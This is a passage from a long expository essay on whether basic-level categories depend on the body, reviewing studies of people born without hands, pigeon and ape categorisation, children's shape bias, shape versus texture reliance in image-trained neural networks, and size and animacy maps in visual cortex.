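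People born without hands provide a further test of this idea. One area of the visual cortex responds to both hands and tools, although they look nothing alike. According to the Harvard Gazette (2017), this area is strongly connected to the brain's network for using tools, which suggests that hands and tools share the area because people use them together. Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2017), in *Sensorimotor-independent development of hands and tools selectivity in the visual cortex*, found the same overlap in four of five people born without hands. So the overlap can develop in people who have never used tools by hand.

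The overlap is not necessarily innate. People born without hands have spent their lives watching others use tools, and might have learned to connect tools with hands that way. People born blind show a similar overlap without ever having seen a tool used, but they might have learned the connection by using their own hands. The brain also develops an area specialised for letters, but only in people who learn to read, so a specialised area is not enough to show that evolution prepared it.

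Other evidence from blind people fits the inherited-domain view less well. In *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues (2020) played sounds from eight categories, including animals, human voices and objects people can handle, to 16 people blind from an early age. The relations among the categories in their visual cortex partly matched those in sighted people who saw pictures (a correlation of 0.34). But the broadest division in sighted people was between living and non-living things, while in blind people it was between humans and everything else, including animals.

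Sighted people who listened to the sounds did not clearly separate living from non-living things either, so the difference may come partly from using sounds. Mahon's participants thought about the objects instead of hearing their sounds. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization. A position paper* also notes that several researchers doubt how specific the division between animals and artefacts in the visual cortex is.

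Even if the view is right, it explains little about the basic level. *Animal* and *tool* are superordinate categories, and *living thing* is broader still. An inherited system for animals could help people separate dogs from hammers without giving them any reason to prefer *dog* to *animal* or *poodle*. Atran proposes that people everywhere expect each kind of plant or animal to have a hidden nature. This proposal singles out a level, but the brain studies did not test it.

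### What these people share with everyone else

People born blind or without hands share everyone else's evolutionary history and live among the same manufactured objects. They also learn the names of things from people who can see and have hands. A blind child whose parents say "bird" when they hear a robin will learn to say it too, even if the child might have grouped animals differently alone. Hauptman and colleagues think that blind people learn words for light largely through language, and ordinary nouns should be no harder to learn that way. If people born blind or without hands have concepts similar to other people's, that is evidence that a person can develop those concepts without sight or hands, but not that the concepts would develop if nobody could see or had hands.

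Many people born without hands also have plenty of experience using objects. *Tool Use and Generalized Motor Programs* points out that they use many tools with their feet, and the brain seems to treat this as much the same activity as using them by hand. Liu, Vannuscorps and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for an effector-independent action system from people born without hands*, scanned people as they reached for and grasped things. The primary areas for movement and touch responded selectively to the foot in people without hands and to the hand in controls. But activity in some higher areas differed between reaching and grasping, whichever body part a person used. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Constructs Human Tool-Using Abilities* describes a later study that found a similar pattern for tool use.

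A defender of the embodiment account could cite these findings as support. If grasping matters more than which body part does it, someone who eats with a fork held in the toes has much the same experience of forks as anyone else. A better test is an object that the person cannot use at all, such as the tools D.C. cannot use or, for the man in the verb study, a saw. But there are few such people to test, and some took part in several of these experiments.

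None of these experiments repeated Rosch's measures at all three levels, though people without hands could complete the tasks. Her students listed many more common movements for basic kinds of tool than for tools in general. Someone who has never used a hammer or a saw would have few movements of their own to list at either level, but could still list many more attributes for *hammer* than for *tool*. If that person also named and recognised hammers fastest as hammers, the preference could not depend on having made the movements. If *tool* came to mind just as easily for that person, and *hammer* had its usual advantage only for people who had used one, the body view would have much stronger evidence than it has now.

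## Pigeons and other animals

Pigeons do not sit on chairs and have no hands to move them. If pigeons can still group chairs together and distinguish them from cars, a learner does not need human movements to learn at least that much of the category.

Psychologists have tested whether pigeons can learn categories since 1964, when Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland gave the birds food for pecking at slides that had a person in them and nothing for pecking at other slides. The birds learned the difference and then applied it to slides they had never seen, which they could not have done just by memorising which of the old slides earned food. *Concept Learning in Animals* (Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues, 2008) reports that pigeons have even learned to pick out underwater photographs of fish, animals they were unlikely to have seen before.

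### Cats, flowers, cars and chairs

Bhatt, Wasserman and colleagues (1988), in *Conceptual Behavior in Pigeons*, had pigeons sort pictures into four categories. This is closer to the game in which a parent points at a picture and asks a child what it is than picking out one category from everything else, because a speaker also chooses among many words. A colour slide of a cat, a flower, a car or a chair appeared on a screen with four keys around it. After the bird had pecked the screen 30 times, the keys lit up and it could peck one. It got food only if it chose the key for that category, for example the top left for cats and the bottom right for chairs.

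The birds trained on ten slides from each category. The slides varied in the object's size, colour, angle and setting. Once the birds were about 80% correct, the researchers added ten new slides per category. The birds were right on 81% of the old slides and 64% of the new ones, where guessing would give 25%. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the cat category with people and showed 2,000 slides once each. The birds averaged 70% correct over the last ten of 50 days, so they could not have relied on remembering individual slides.

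These results do not show which level the birds were using, since the categories *animal* and *furniture* would have worked as well as *cat* and *chair*. Vonk (2013), in *Matching based on biological categories in Orangutans (Pongo abelii) and a Gorilla*, makes a similar objection to a study in which rats told chairs from flowers and cars from people. The rats might only have separated living things from nonliving things.

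### The same birds at two levels

Roberts and Mazmanian compared levels directly in 1988, with pigeons, squirrel monkeys and people. Their subjects had to tell kingfishers from other birds, birds from other animals, and animals from non-animals. People found all three problems easy. According to Vonk, the pigeons and monkeys had trouble telling birds from other animals, although *bird* should be the easiest category if animals favour the same level as people.

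Collet, Fize and VanRullen (2015) describe the results differently in *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization*, reporting that both species did well at every level after training but poorly with new pictures. They suspect that the training set of 36 to 40 pairs of pictures was small enough to encourage memorising. In a 1998 study with 340 pictures, monkeys told animals from other things about as well as people did. Roberts and Mazmanian's middle problem was also hard because birds look more like other animals than animals look like objects, which has little to do with generality.

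In 2004 Olga Lazareva and two colleagues avoided some of these problems by having pigeons sort the same photographs at two levels. When four keys lit up, the bird had to choose between car, chair, flower and person. When two other keys lit up, it had to choose between two broader groups, cars with chairs or flowers with people. The two tasks were mixed in random order. The researchers put every object on a plain grey background and balanced the colours across categories so that the birds couldn't sort by either. Since a guess is right half the time with two keys and a quarter of the time with four, they compared the tasks with a measure that corrects for guessing. On that measure, 78% correct with four keys is as good as 89% with two.

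The birds learned *car* and *chair* faster than the broader group that contained both. With flowers and people, they were slightly faster at the broader level, though the difference could be due to chance. When they got a flower or a person wrong, they chose the other of those two categories 47% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. They did not mix up cars and chairs more often than expected by chance.

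Lazareva, Soto and Wasserman (2010), in *Effect of between-category similarity on basic level superiority in pigeons*, suspected that the advantage depended on how alike the categories looked to the birds. To measure that similarity, they used eight other pigeons, which they did not train to sort anything. The birds first earned food by pecking at any of 40 photographs. Then only eight of the photographs, all from one category, earned food, and the researchers counted pecks at the other 32, which came equally from all four categories. When the eight photographs showed cars, 44% of the unrewarded pecks went to other cars, compared with 25% expected by chance. The figures for chairs, flowers and people were 35%, 50% and 41%.

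The remaining pecks showed which categories the birds confused. Lazareva and colleagues used them to draw a map on which similar categories lie close together. Chairs were nearest to flowers and farthest from cars. The researchers then trained four new pigeons with the same photographs but different broad groups, putting cars with people and chairs with flowers.

| Categories in the broader group | Distance on the map | What the birds learned faster |
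|---|---|---|
| Cars and chairs | 0.81 | The separate categories |
| Flowers and people | 0.65 | No reliable difference |
| Cars and people | 0.58 | The broader group |
| Chairs and flowers | 0.44 | The broader group |

So the basic level had an advantage only when the broader group combined categories that looked very different to the birds. Two keys may be easier to learn than four for other reasons, but the number of keys was the same in both experiments, so it cannot explain why the result changed. The finer details are less certain because each experiment had only four birds. For example, flowers and people were not reliably farther apart than cars and people, yet the broader group had a clear advantage only with cars and people.

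This reversal favours the world view, as Hoffmann and Ziessler's experiment with invented drawings does, because the easier level changed while the learners' bodies did not. But English has no word for cars and people together, so the reversal is weak evidence of how pigeons would treat *furniture*.

### Apes and bears

Vonk and Suzanne MacDonald gave orangutans and a gorilla problems at three levels on a touchscreen. The narrowest included telling their own species from humans, the middle one was telling primates from other animals, and the broadest was telling animals from everything else. The orangutans learned the first two quickly and had slightly more difficulty with the broadest. The gorilla learned all three but had most trouble with the middle one. Both results provide little evidence about the basic level as Rosch defined it, because *primate* is much broader than *monkey* or *dog*.

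Vonk's later experiment came closer. Four of the orangutans and the gorilla touched a photograph, which then disappeared, and chose which of two new photographs went with it. In the first part, the correct photograph usually showed the same species, or a close relative for gibbons and lemurs. In the second, it showed a different species from the same class, such as a blenny to go with a stingray, since both are fish. *Fish* and *bird* were basic categories for Rosch's students. Both kinds of ape soon did better than chance. The orangutans matched at both levels from the start, while the gorilla had to learn the broader matches, so the apes showed no sign of a general preference for the middle level.

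Two chimpanzees that worked on problems similar to the first set needed more sessions as the categories became broader. Vonk, Jett and colleagues (2013), in *Natural Category Discrimination in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) at Three Levels of Abstraction*, found that the chimpanzees were more accurate with pictures that people considered less typical of a category. The chimpanzees may have been comparing each picture with animals they knew, which might not be the ones people find typical.

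Bears are less closely related to people than apes are, and they have paws instead of grasping hands. Vonk, Jett and Mosteller (2012) tested three bears in *Concept Formation In American Black Bears, Ursus americanus*. At each level, at least one bear did better than chance and carried what it had learned over to new pictures. The bear that started with the broadest problems later did best on them, which suggests that the order of training can affect which level looks easy. These studies tested so few animals, and used such different categories for different species, that they can't show whether an animal's body affects the level it finds easiest.

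### Learning from shared elements

Soto and Wasserman, in *Error-Driven Learning in Visual Categorization and Object Recognition*, explain how a pigeon could sort photographs by category without knowing, for example, what chairs are for. In their model, the bird registers each photograph as a set of elements. Some elements occur in only one photograph and others in many photographs of the same category. The researchers do not specify what the elements are. They assign them at random, but make two photographs from the same category more likely to share elements than two from different categories.

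Each element has a link to each key, and the bird tends to peck the key with the greatest total strength. After every trial, the strength *V* of each active link changes by

Δ*V* = αβ(λ − Σ*V*)

Here Σ*V* is the total strength of the links from all the elements in the photograph, λ is the total that the outcome can support (say, 1 for food and 0 for no food), and α and β determine how fast the bird learns. The part in brackets is the error in the bird's prediction, so learning stops once the bird predicts the outcome correctly.

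A simplified case shows why this produces categories. Suppose each chair photograph has one element that all chairs share and one of its own. The links from both elements strengthen equally whenever the photograph appears, but the shared element's link also strengthens whenever any other chair appears. With one training photograph, the two links end at 0.5 each. With four, the shared link ends at 0.8 and each of the others at 0.2, and with 12 the shared link reaches about 0.92. A new chair shares only that element with the old ones, so the bird should do better with it after training on more photographs.

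Real pigeons classify new pictures more accurately when they have trained on more examples of each category. In an experiment that Zentall and colleagues describe, birds trained on one example of each category were right on 27% of new pictures, barely above chance. Those trained on four examples were right on 45%, and those trained on 12 were right on 62%. The birds with more examples also took longer to learn, as the full model predicts.

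The model has since predicted new effects. Soto and Wasserman found one of them in pigeons in *A Category-Overshadowing Effect in Pigeons* and reported that others had appeared in both pigeons and people. Turner and Wasserman (2023) similarly concluded in *The pigeon as a machine* that a simple associative mechanism may account for pigeons' success on a wide range of category tasks, including some that seem to require more advanced thought.

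But Soto and Wasserman's model assumes that photographs of chairs have more in common with one another than with photographs of cars. It explains how a bird could use this similarity but doesn't explain why it exists. The simulations also left out similarities between categories, so they could not have produced the reversal that Lazareva and colleagues found. The model could include these similarities by letting categories share elements. Very similar categories should then be easier to group together and harder to tell apart.

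### Learning a level and choosing one

The pigeon experiments count against the idea that a learner needs human movements to group chairs together. The birds pecked at everything, and the experimenters decided which key went with which category, so the birds could not have used their own movements to learn which photographs belonged together. Pigeons also don't need to have a use for the things they sort. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* lists pigeons that learned to tell cubist from impressionist paintings and benign from malignant breast tissue. Nasrini takes the work with tissue as evidence that animals can sort complex images without experience of the things pictured.

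A defender of the embodiment account can reply that sorting photographs requires much less than having the concept of a chair. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) support this reply by arguing that pigeons probably rely on a few visual features in such tasks. Chairs also look alike partly because people build them to fit human bodies, so a bird that recognises their shape benefits indirectly from the way people sit. Cats and flowers don't get their shapes this way, yet pigeons sort them just as well.

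The more serious limitation is that the experimenters chose the categories and rewarded the birds for using them. The birds' success shows that a pigeon can learn to sort at the level of *chair*, but not that it would choose that level by itself.

Some experiments come closer to showing how animals group things when they aren't rewarded for it. One compared pigeons that learned ordinary categories with pigeons that learned arbitrary sets, each a mixture of cats, flowers, cars and chairs. After about 40 days, the first group was right 79% of the time and the second 44%. If all the photographs had looked equally different to the birds, the two tasks should have been equally hard. The wasted pecks that Lazareva and colleagues counted are better evidence, because those birds got no reward for pecking at other chairs.

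Monkeys make similar mistakes. In a 1982 study, rhesus monkeys moved a lever one way if two pictures were identical and the other way if they were not. They were more likely to mistake two different pictures for identical ones if both showed fruit. They also treated human faces as similar to monkey faces, and trees as similar to flowers, so some of their groups were broader than the experimenters' categories. Murai and colleagues tested infant monkeys, chimpanzees and humans on mammals, furniture and vehicles, using the tendency to look longer at something new. According to Vonk, the results suggest that all three primates may form categories without training, at least at this broad level.

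To find out which level an animal chooses, researchers would need to let it draw the boundary itself. They could show a monkey kitchen chairs until it lost interest, then show it an armchair, a table and a dog, and see which renewed its interest. If the table did but the armchair did not, the monkey would be grouping things at the level of *chair*. With pigeons, they could give food only for pecking at kitchen chairs and count the pecks at everything else. If the pigeons pecked much less at tables than at armchairs, but only slightly less at dogs than at tables, that would point to the same level. Researchers would have to repeat this with many taxonomies, since one unusual set of pictures could decide the result.

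None of these unrewarded experiments compared all three levels in this way. But the pigeons' unrewarded pecks show that they see chairs as more like other chairs than like cars, flowers or people, which agrees with the human category. Above that level they seem to differ from people, who would group chairs with cars, as manufactured things, much more readily than with flowers.

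## Shape and texture in children and image-trained networks

Pigeons can learn to sort photographs of cars and chairs, but it is hard to tell which features they use. A chair's typical outline, surface and function usually occur together, so a learner could identify it from any one of them. To find out which features a learner relies on, researchers have to make objects or pictures in which the features conflict. They did this first with toddlers and later with neural networks.

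### Which of these is a dax?

In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed children an unfamiliar object, gave it an invented name and asked which other objects had the same name. Some matched the first object in shape, and others in size or texture. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues reviewed 30 years of such experiments in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, and report that by about the age of two children consistently choose the object with the same shape. This tendency to extend a name to objects of the same shape is called the shape bias. A learner that goes by surface pattern instead has a texture bias.

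The shape bias usually leads a child to apply a new word to a basic-level category, because things in the same basic category tend to have similar outlines. A child who hears "car" and applies it to things of the same shape will mostly be right.

A child's vocabulary predicts the shape bias better than age does. *Shape and the first hundred nouns* (Robinson, 2004) summarises a study that followed eight children, starting when they used fewer than 25 nouns. As they learned more nouns, they paid more attention to shape in the naming test and began to pick up new nouns faster.

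*Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2002) tested whether learning names causes the bias by training eight 17-month-olds, who were too young to show it reliably. Once a week for seven weeks, each child played with pairs of objects that had names such as "zup" and "wif". The objects in each pair shared a shape but differed in colour, texture and size. The children later extended these names to new objects by shape 88% of the time, compared with 36% for eight untrained children. Guessing would give 33%. With new names and new objects, the figures were 70% and 34%. Outside the laboratory, the trained children also learned an average of 41 new object names over eight weeks, compared with 14 for the untrained children. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

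A second experiment varied the training, again with eight children in each group.

| Training | New objects in the trained categories | New names for new kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Names for categories based on shape | 66% chose by shape | 65% chose by shape |
| The same objects without names | 62% chose by shape | 32% chose by shape |
| Names for categories based on colour or texture | 67% chose by the trained property | 34% chose by shape |

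The children who heard no names learned what shape each set of objects had, but they did not conclude that names in general go with shapes. They had played with the same objects as the children who heard names, so handling the objects was not enough to teach them the general rule. The groups of children were small, parents supplied the vocabulary counts, and few real categories depend on shape as perfectly as these did. Still, the experiment is good evidence that learning names can cause a shape bias.

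### Shape as a clue

Psychologists disagree about why children use shape. Smith and her colleagues think hearing a noun directs a child's attention to shape because nouns and shape have gone together in the child's past experience. Others think children are looking for things of the same kind, and use shape because it is usually a good clue to an object's kind and function. Both accounts predict that children will choose by shape when they know nothing else about an object.

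The accounts differ when children know more. Even three-year-olds can extend a name to new objects based on a part whose function they know, which suggests that children use shape partly as a clue to function. Children also rely on shape more when learning a new category than when they know the category well. Kucker and colleagues conclude that the shape bias mainly affects a child's first guess about what a name means.

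But what a child treats as a clue also depends on what they have learned from language. Japanese has one verb for saying that a living thing is present and another for non-living things. In one experiment, children saw objects with short pipe cleaners attached, which could look like legs. Japanese-speaking children who heard the verb for living things extended the objects' names only to things with the same shape and texture, as if the objects were animals. English-speaking children went by shape alone. The setting can matter too. Sixteen-month-olds in a high chair, where they usually eat soft food, paid more attention to material than those at an ordinary table.

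These findings fit the idea of learned associations well, but children could be using those associations to work out what kind of thing an object is. If shape is a clue to function, the body could still matter indirectly, because a chair's function depends on people who sit. A network that only classifies photographs does not use chairs, so researchers can use one to test whether a learner would rely on shape without needing to know an object's function.

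### A cat with elephant skin

Convolutional neural networks detect small patterns in an image, such as edges, and combine them into larger ones. Many researchers therefore assumed that these networks recognise objects by shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) checked this with a cue-conflict test, in which each picture has the shape of one category and the texture of another. They used a computer to redraw one image with the surface patterns of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

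People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, including cat, elephant, chair and car. The researchers gave the same pictures to four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

People's shape bias was 96%, compared with 43% for AlexNet, 31% for GoogLeNet, 22% for ResNet-50 and 17% for VGG-16. Yet people and networks had given almost the same answers to the ordinary photographs that the researchers used to make these pictures. Two learners can therefore agree on every label while relying on different attributes, and the difference may appear only when a test separates those attributes.

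The networks had little need to learn overall shapes. A similar network that could use only patches of nine by nine pixels included the right ImageNet label in its top five guesses 70% of the time, compared with 93% for ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture a poor guide to the label. On these pictures, the patch-based network's score fell to 10%. ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, with no change to its design.

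The test doesn't measure which level a network prefers. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, many as specific as "tabby cat", and the researchers themselves converted the networks' answers into the 16 broader categories.

### Do networks really prefer texture?

The idea that networks prefer texture was influential for years, but *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) describes three faults in the test. The borrowed textures included colours and pieces of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture than shape to use. And people answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to rely on shape.

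Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut a picture into nine squares and shuffled them. Cutting it into 36 squares also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. The table shows how accurate 20 people and three of the networks remained, as a percentage of their accuracy on the original pictures.

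| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape hurt ResNet-50's performance far more than reducing texture did, so Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. However, they did not remove the two equally. By their measures, the filter left about half of the texture, while cutting the picture into 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. Reducing texture also hurt ResNet-50's performance much more than people's. The experiment therefore shows that small pieces of outline matter a great deal to these networks, but it doesn't rule out that the networks also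 use texture more than people do.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also pointed out, in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, that a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They made pictures of shapes without texture and of textures without shape, and scored each answer as one divided by the rank of the correct label, so second place scored half a point. Texture accounted for 0.77 of ResNet-50's combined score on the original cue-conflict pictures but only 0.49 on the new ones. These figures measure slightly different things, because the new pictures test how well a network can use each cue alone, while the original ones test which cue it follows when the two disagree.

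The features a network relies on also depend on what it has to learn. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on several kinds of image and found that it relied most on shape for everyday photographs. It relied more on texture for satellite images, which makes sense for categories such as fields and housing, and more on colour for medical images.

### What larger models rely on

Many newer models do favour shape. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested image generators by using them to judge which category name best fitted each cue-conflict picture. Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%, close to the human figure. Kim and colleagues also found a preference for shape in two families of large models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. OpenCLIP learns from images with captions but DINOv2 learns from images alone, so a model can favour shape without learning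 from captions. The researchers did, however, use labels to train the final step that named the objects.

Image generators differ from ordinary classifiers in size, design and training data, so it is hard to know why they favour shape. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept these the same and varied only what the network had to learn. They used the fact that the probability of an image together with its label has two parts:

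log P(image, label) = log P(label | image) + log P(image)

An ordinary classifier learns how to label an image but not what images are like in general. Networks that learned a mixture of the two matched people best on all six of the researchers' tests, including the cue-conflict test. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that blurring the images given to an ordinary classifier can reproduce some of the generators' advantage.

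Language can also affect how much networks rely on shape or texture. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), networks trained with help from language relied less on texture and more on shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that vision-language models tend to favour shape by default, and that the wording of the question can move them towards either cue.

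But a model that prefers shape over texture, as people do, may still weigh other evidence differently. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on seven other conflicts. One combined the coarse pattern of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People named the object in the coarse pattern 80% of the time, compared with 42% to 60% for the four models in the main comparison. When a picture of one object had another object's name written over it, people chose the pictured object 68% of the time, but models from a single family ranged from 29% to 97%. Nearly all the models could recognise at least one of the objects in most of the pictures, so the differences came mainly from how they weighed the evidence.

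### The level of the labels

People choose the labels and write the captions that many of these networks learn from. In *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) tested how much the level of the labels matters by comparing two networks of the same design, both trained on ImageNet photographs. One learned the usual 1,000 labels, such as "Dalmatian", and the other learned 308 basic-level labels, such as "dog".

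The network trained with specific labels split dogs into several groups, while the one trained with basic labels kept the breeds together. The basic-label network also separated natural things from artificial ones, although none of its labels marked that distinction. Its internal similarities explained 57% of the variation in people's similarity ratings for pairs of pictures, compared with 38% for the specific-label network. This advantage may not be general, since a comparable network in earlier research did about as well with specific labels.

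Peterson and colleagues then simulated an experiment in which people who saw a Dalmatian called a "dax" often applied the name to other breeds. The network with basic labels generalised similarly. The one with specific labels did so only very weakly, though even that suggests that dogs' similar appearance was enough to group them slightly.

People supplied the label "dog", so the second network's grouping of dogs is not independent evidence for the basic level. Even a network trained without labels learns from photographs that people took, often with one object in the middle of the frame.

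### Hands, eyes and the order of images

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu, Thorat and colleagues tested whether a network would rely on shape if its training images changed as a child's vision does. Newborns see blurred images with little colour and miss faint differences between light and dark. The researchers adjusted training photographs to imitate how vision develops from birth to age 25, then tested the networks with sharp pictures.

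Researchers trained several versions of ResNet-50 on 1.5 million photographs with 565 basic-level labels. With ordinary training, the network's shape bias was 34%. One version with child-like training reached 70% and was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs (65% compared with 63%). Another reached 90%, within the human range. All the versions learned from the same photographs and labels, so basic-level labels alone do not produce a strong shape bias.

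Training that imitated only the development of sharp vision produced a shape bias of 41%, while training that imitated only the development of contrast sensitivity produced 73%. Lu and colleagues explain that the strongest patterns of light and dark mostly show an object's overall structure, while faint ones mostly show texture. Removing the faint patterns early in training therefore leaves the network with mainly shape to learn from. Shuffling the order of the simulated ages weakened the effect.

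A high shape bias doesn't always mean that a network recognises whole shapes. Lu and colleagues also used pictures in which the elements of a scene together form the shape of an unrelated object. A network trained on repainted photographs had a high shape bias but identified only 14% of these shapes. The best child-like version identified 36%, compared with 15% for GPT-4o and 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, two large models since superseded. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with pictures that contain the same small parts in different overall arrangements. Across 86 networks, shape bias did not fully explain how well they recognised the arrangements.

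Lu's networks had no hands and never used an object, so a learner does not need to grasp things to rely on shape. The embodiment account could still explain part of this result if the body includes the eyes, because the researchers copied the way human vision develops. Hands may also help children get more useful views of objects. Toddlers turn objects over as they play and see them from many sides, and Kucker and colleagues suggest that this helps them learn three-dimensional shapes.

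The cue-conflict test also differs from the one Landau and her colleagues gave to children. It requires naming familiar categories, whereas the children had to extend a new name from a single example. Geirhos and colleagues mention an earlier study in which networks, like children, gave more weight to shape than to colour, but also note evidence against it. Neither result suggests that hands are necessary. People born blind can learn shapes by touch, and networks can learn them from pictures, so there is more than one way a learner can come to use shape.

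## Object size and animacy in the brain and in networks

Networks can learn to recognise objects by shape without ever handling them, but people's brains may still organise objects by what people do with them. The brain's visual areas broadly separate large objects from small ones, which people use differently, and animate things, which are alive and move themselves, from inanimate ones. Both divisions might come from the body. They are coarser than the basic level, since chairs, tables and pianos are all large and inanimate, so neither can explain why people say "chair". But researchers can look for the same divisions in networks that have never acted, to test whether a division that suits human action has to come from acting.

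### A map of preferences

People recognise objects largely with the occipitotemporal cortex, an area at the back of the brain that extends along its underside and sides. Faces, bodies and scenes each have small regions there that respond much more strongly to them than to other things. Shoes and cars have no such regions and activate most of the area to varying degrees.

A brain scanner measures this activity in cubes of tissue about three millimetres across. Each cube might respond slightly more to large objects or to small ones. Size organises the cortex if cubes that respond more to the same size lie together, in much the same places in different people, rather than being mixed at random. Such a layout would not show that size itself is the cause, because large objects also differ from small ones in shape, weight and use, and any of these could produce the same layout.

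In *A Real-World Size Organization of Object Responses in Occipitotemporal Cortex*, Konkle and Oliva (2012) showed 12 people pictures of 200 large objects, such as cars and pianos, and 200 small ones, such as strawberries and safety pins. All the pictures were the same size on the screen. On the underside of the brain, a strip near the midline responded more to large objects, and a strip farther out responded more to small ones. In another eight people, the regions where this difference was clearest responded 1.5 to 1.7 times as strongly to one size of object as to the other. Enlarging or shrinking the pictures did not change which objects a region responded to more strongly.

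The researchers then asked eight people to imagine objects at the wrong size, such as a peach as big as a car and a piano as small as a matchbox. In the left half of the brain, the small-object regions still responded more to giant peaches than to tiny pianos. The large-object regions showed the opposite tendency, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). So these regions seem to respond to an object's kind or shape, and not simply to what a person could do with it at the imagined size, such as hold it in one hand.

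### Large and small animals

Konkle and Caramazza (2013), in *Tripartite Organization of the Ventral Stream by Animacy and Object Size*, added animals. They showed 15 people 240 pictures, divided equally among large animals, small animals, large objects and small objects. They defined size relative to the human body. A person could hold the small things in one or two hands, and the large objects could support a person's weight.

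Konkle and Caramazza measured the response to each group at a series of points across the visual cortex. The patterns for large and small animals were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for large and small objects. They concluded that the cortex has three kinds of zone: one responds most to large objects, one to small objects and one to animals of any size.

The way people use objects and respond to animals could explain this. People pick up small objects, but they sit on large ones or use them as landmarks. An animal's size matters less, because small animals can be dangerous too, and people need to work out what an animal of any size intends to do. Each kind of zone might therefore have its own connections to other parts of the brain, such as those that guide reaching or navigation.

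Shape could explain the result equally well. Small objects tend to be rounder and large ones boxier, while large and small animals may have similar arrangements of parts. Konkle and Oliva give a physical reason why shape should vary with size. If an object doubles in every dimension, it weighs eight times as much but rests on four times the area, so a form that works for a small object may collapse when it is larger. They also note that a car 30 feet away takes up about 30 degrees of a person's view, but a raisin would nearly have to touch the eye to take up as much. Large objects therefore reach the edges of vision more often, and the strip of cortex near the midline responds more to them.

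Konkle and Oliva suspect that shape, viewing distance and action all contribute. These factors depend on the body to different degrees. Gravity limits the shape of large objects regardless of who uses them, while the usual viewing distance depends partly on the viewer's size and habits.

### Pictures that nobody can recognise

Long, Yu and Konkle (2018), in *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream*, tested the role of visual features with pictures called texforms. A computer program makes a texform by keeping a picture's texture and rough form but removing its clear outlines, so people can no longer tell that it shows, for example, a cat. Texforms still produced the large-scale layout in the cortex. Measures of curvature predicted the patterns of activity well, which fits the shape explanation.

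The response is also fast. Wang, Janini and Konkle, in *Mid-level Feature Differences Support Early Animacy and Object Size Distinctions*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 18 people. A computer could use the recordings to distinguish animals from objects, and large things from small ones, as early with texforms as with the original pictures. An earlier study found no information about size in responses to texforms, and found information about animacy only at its slowest rate of five pictures per second. But that study showed pictures so quickly that each one may have disrupted the response to the one before.

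Texforms keep both form and texture, so they cannot show which of the two matters. Huang, Song and Liu (2022), in *Real-world size of objects serves as an axis of object space*, separated form from texture by scanning people as they looked at plain silhouettes or patches of texture. Only the silhouettes produced the usual layout by size.

These experiments count against the idea that the brain separates large objects from small ones only after a person has recognised the object and recalled its use. They do not explain why the brain is sensitive to these shapes. The sensitivity could still have developed to guide action, because boxiness might be a useful early sign that an object is something to sit on or walk around.

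Animacy in the brain seems to depend on more than looks. Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019), in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, studied both how easy an animal is to recognise by sight as an animal and how much people think of it as an agent. Each factor explained a separate part of why the cortex represents some animals as more animate than others.

### Separating size from grasping

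Nearly everything people can grasp is small, so it is hard to tell whether the cortex responds to size or to graspability. Stoinski, Konkle and Hebart (2026), in *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex*, tackled this with a much more varied set of pictures. They analysed brain scans of three people who had each seen 8,640 photographs of 720 kinds of thing. Other people had rated each kind on 15 properties, including size, weight, animacy, curvature and how easy it is to hold and grasp.

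When two properties are correlated, adding one to a model that already includes the other improves its predictions only a little. The researchers therefore added each property to all 2¹⁴ (16,384) possible combinations of the other 14 and averaged the improvement in predictions.

No single property best explained responses throughout the cortex. In areas that respond more to large objects, whether people can move an object explained slightly more of the response than its size did. This gives the action explanation a little support, since what people can move depends on their strength. But in the area usually linked to small objects, where grasping should matter most, size and weight both predicted the response slightly better than ease of grasping. In areas that respond to faces and bodies, a thing's ability to move by itself explained considerably more of the response than animacy did.

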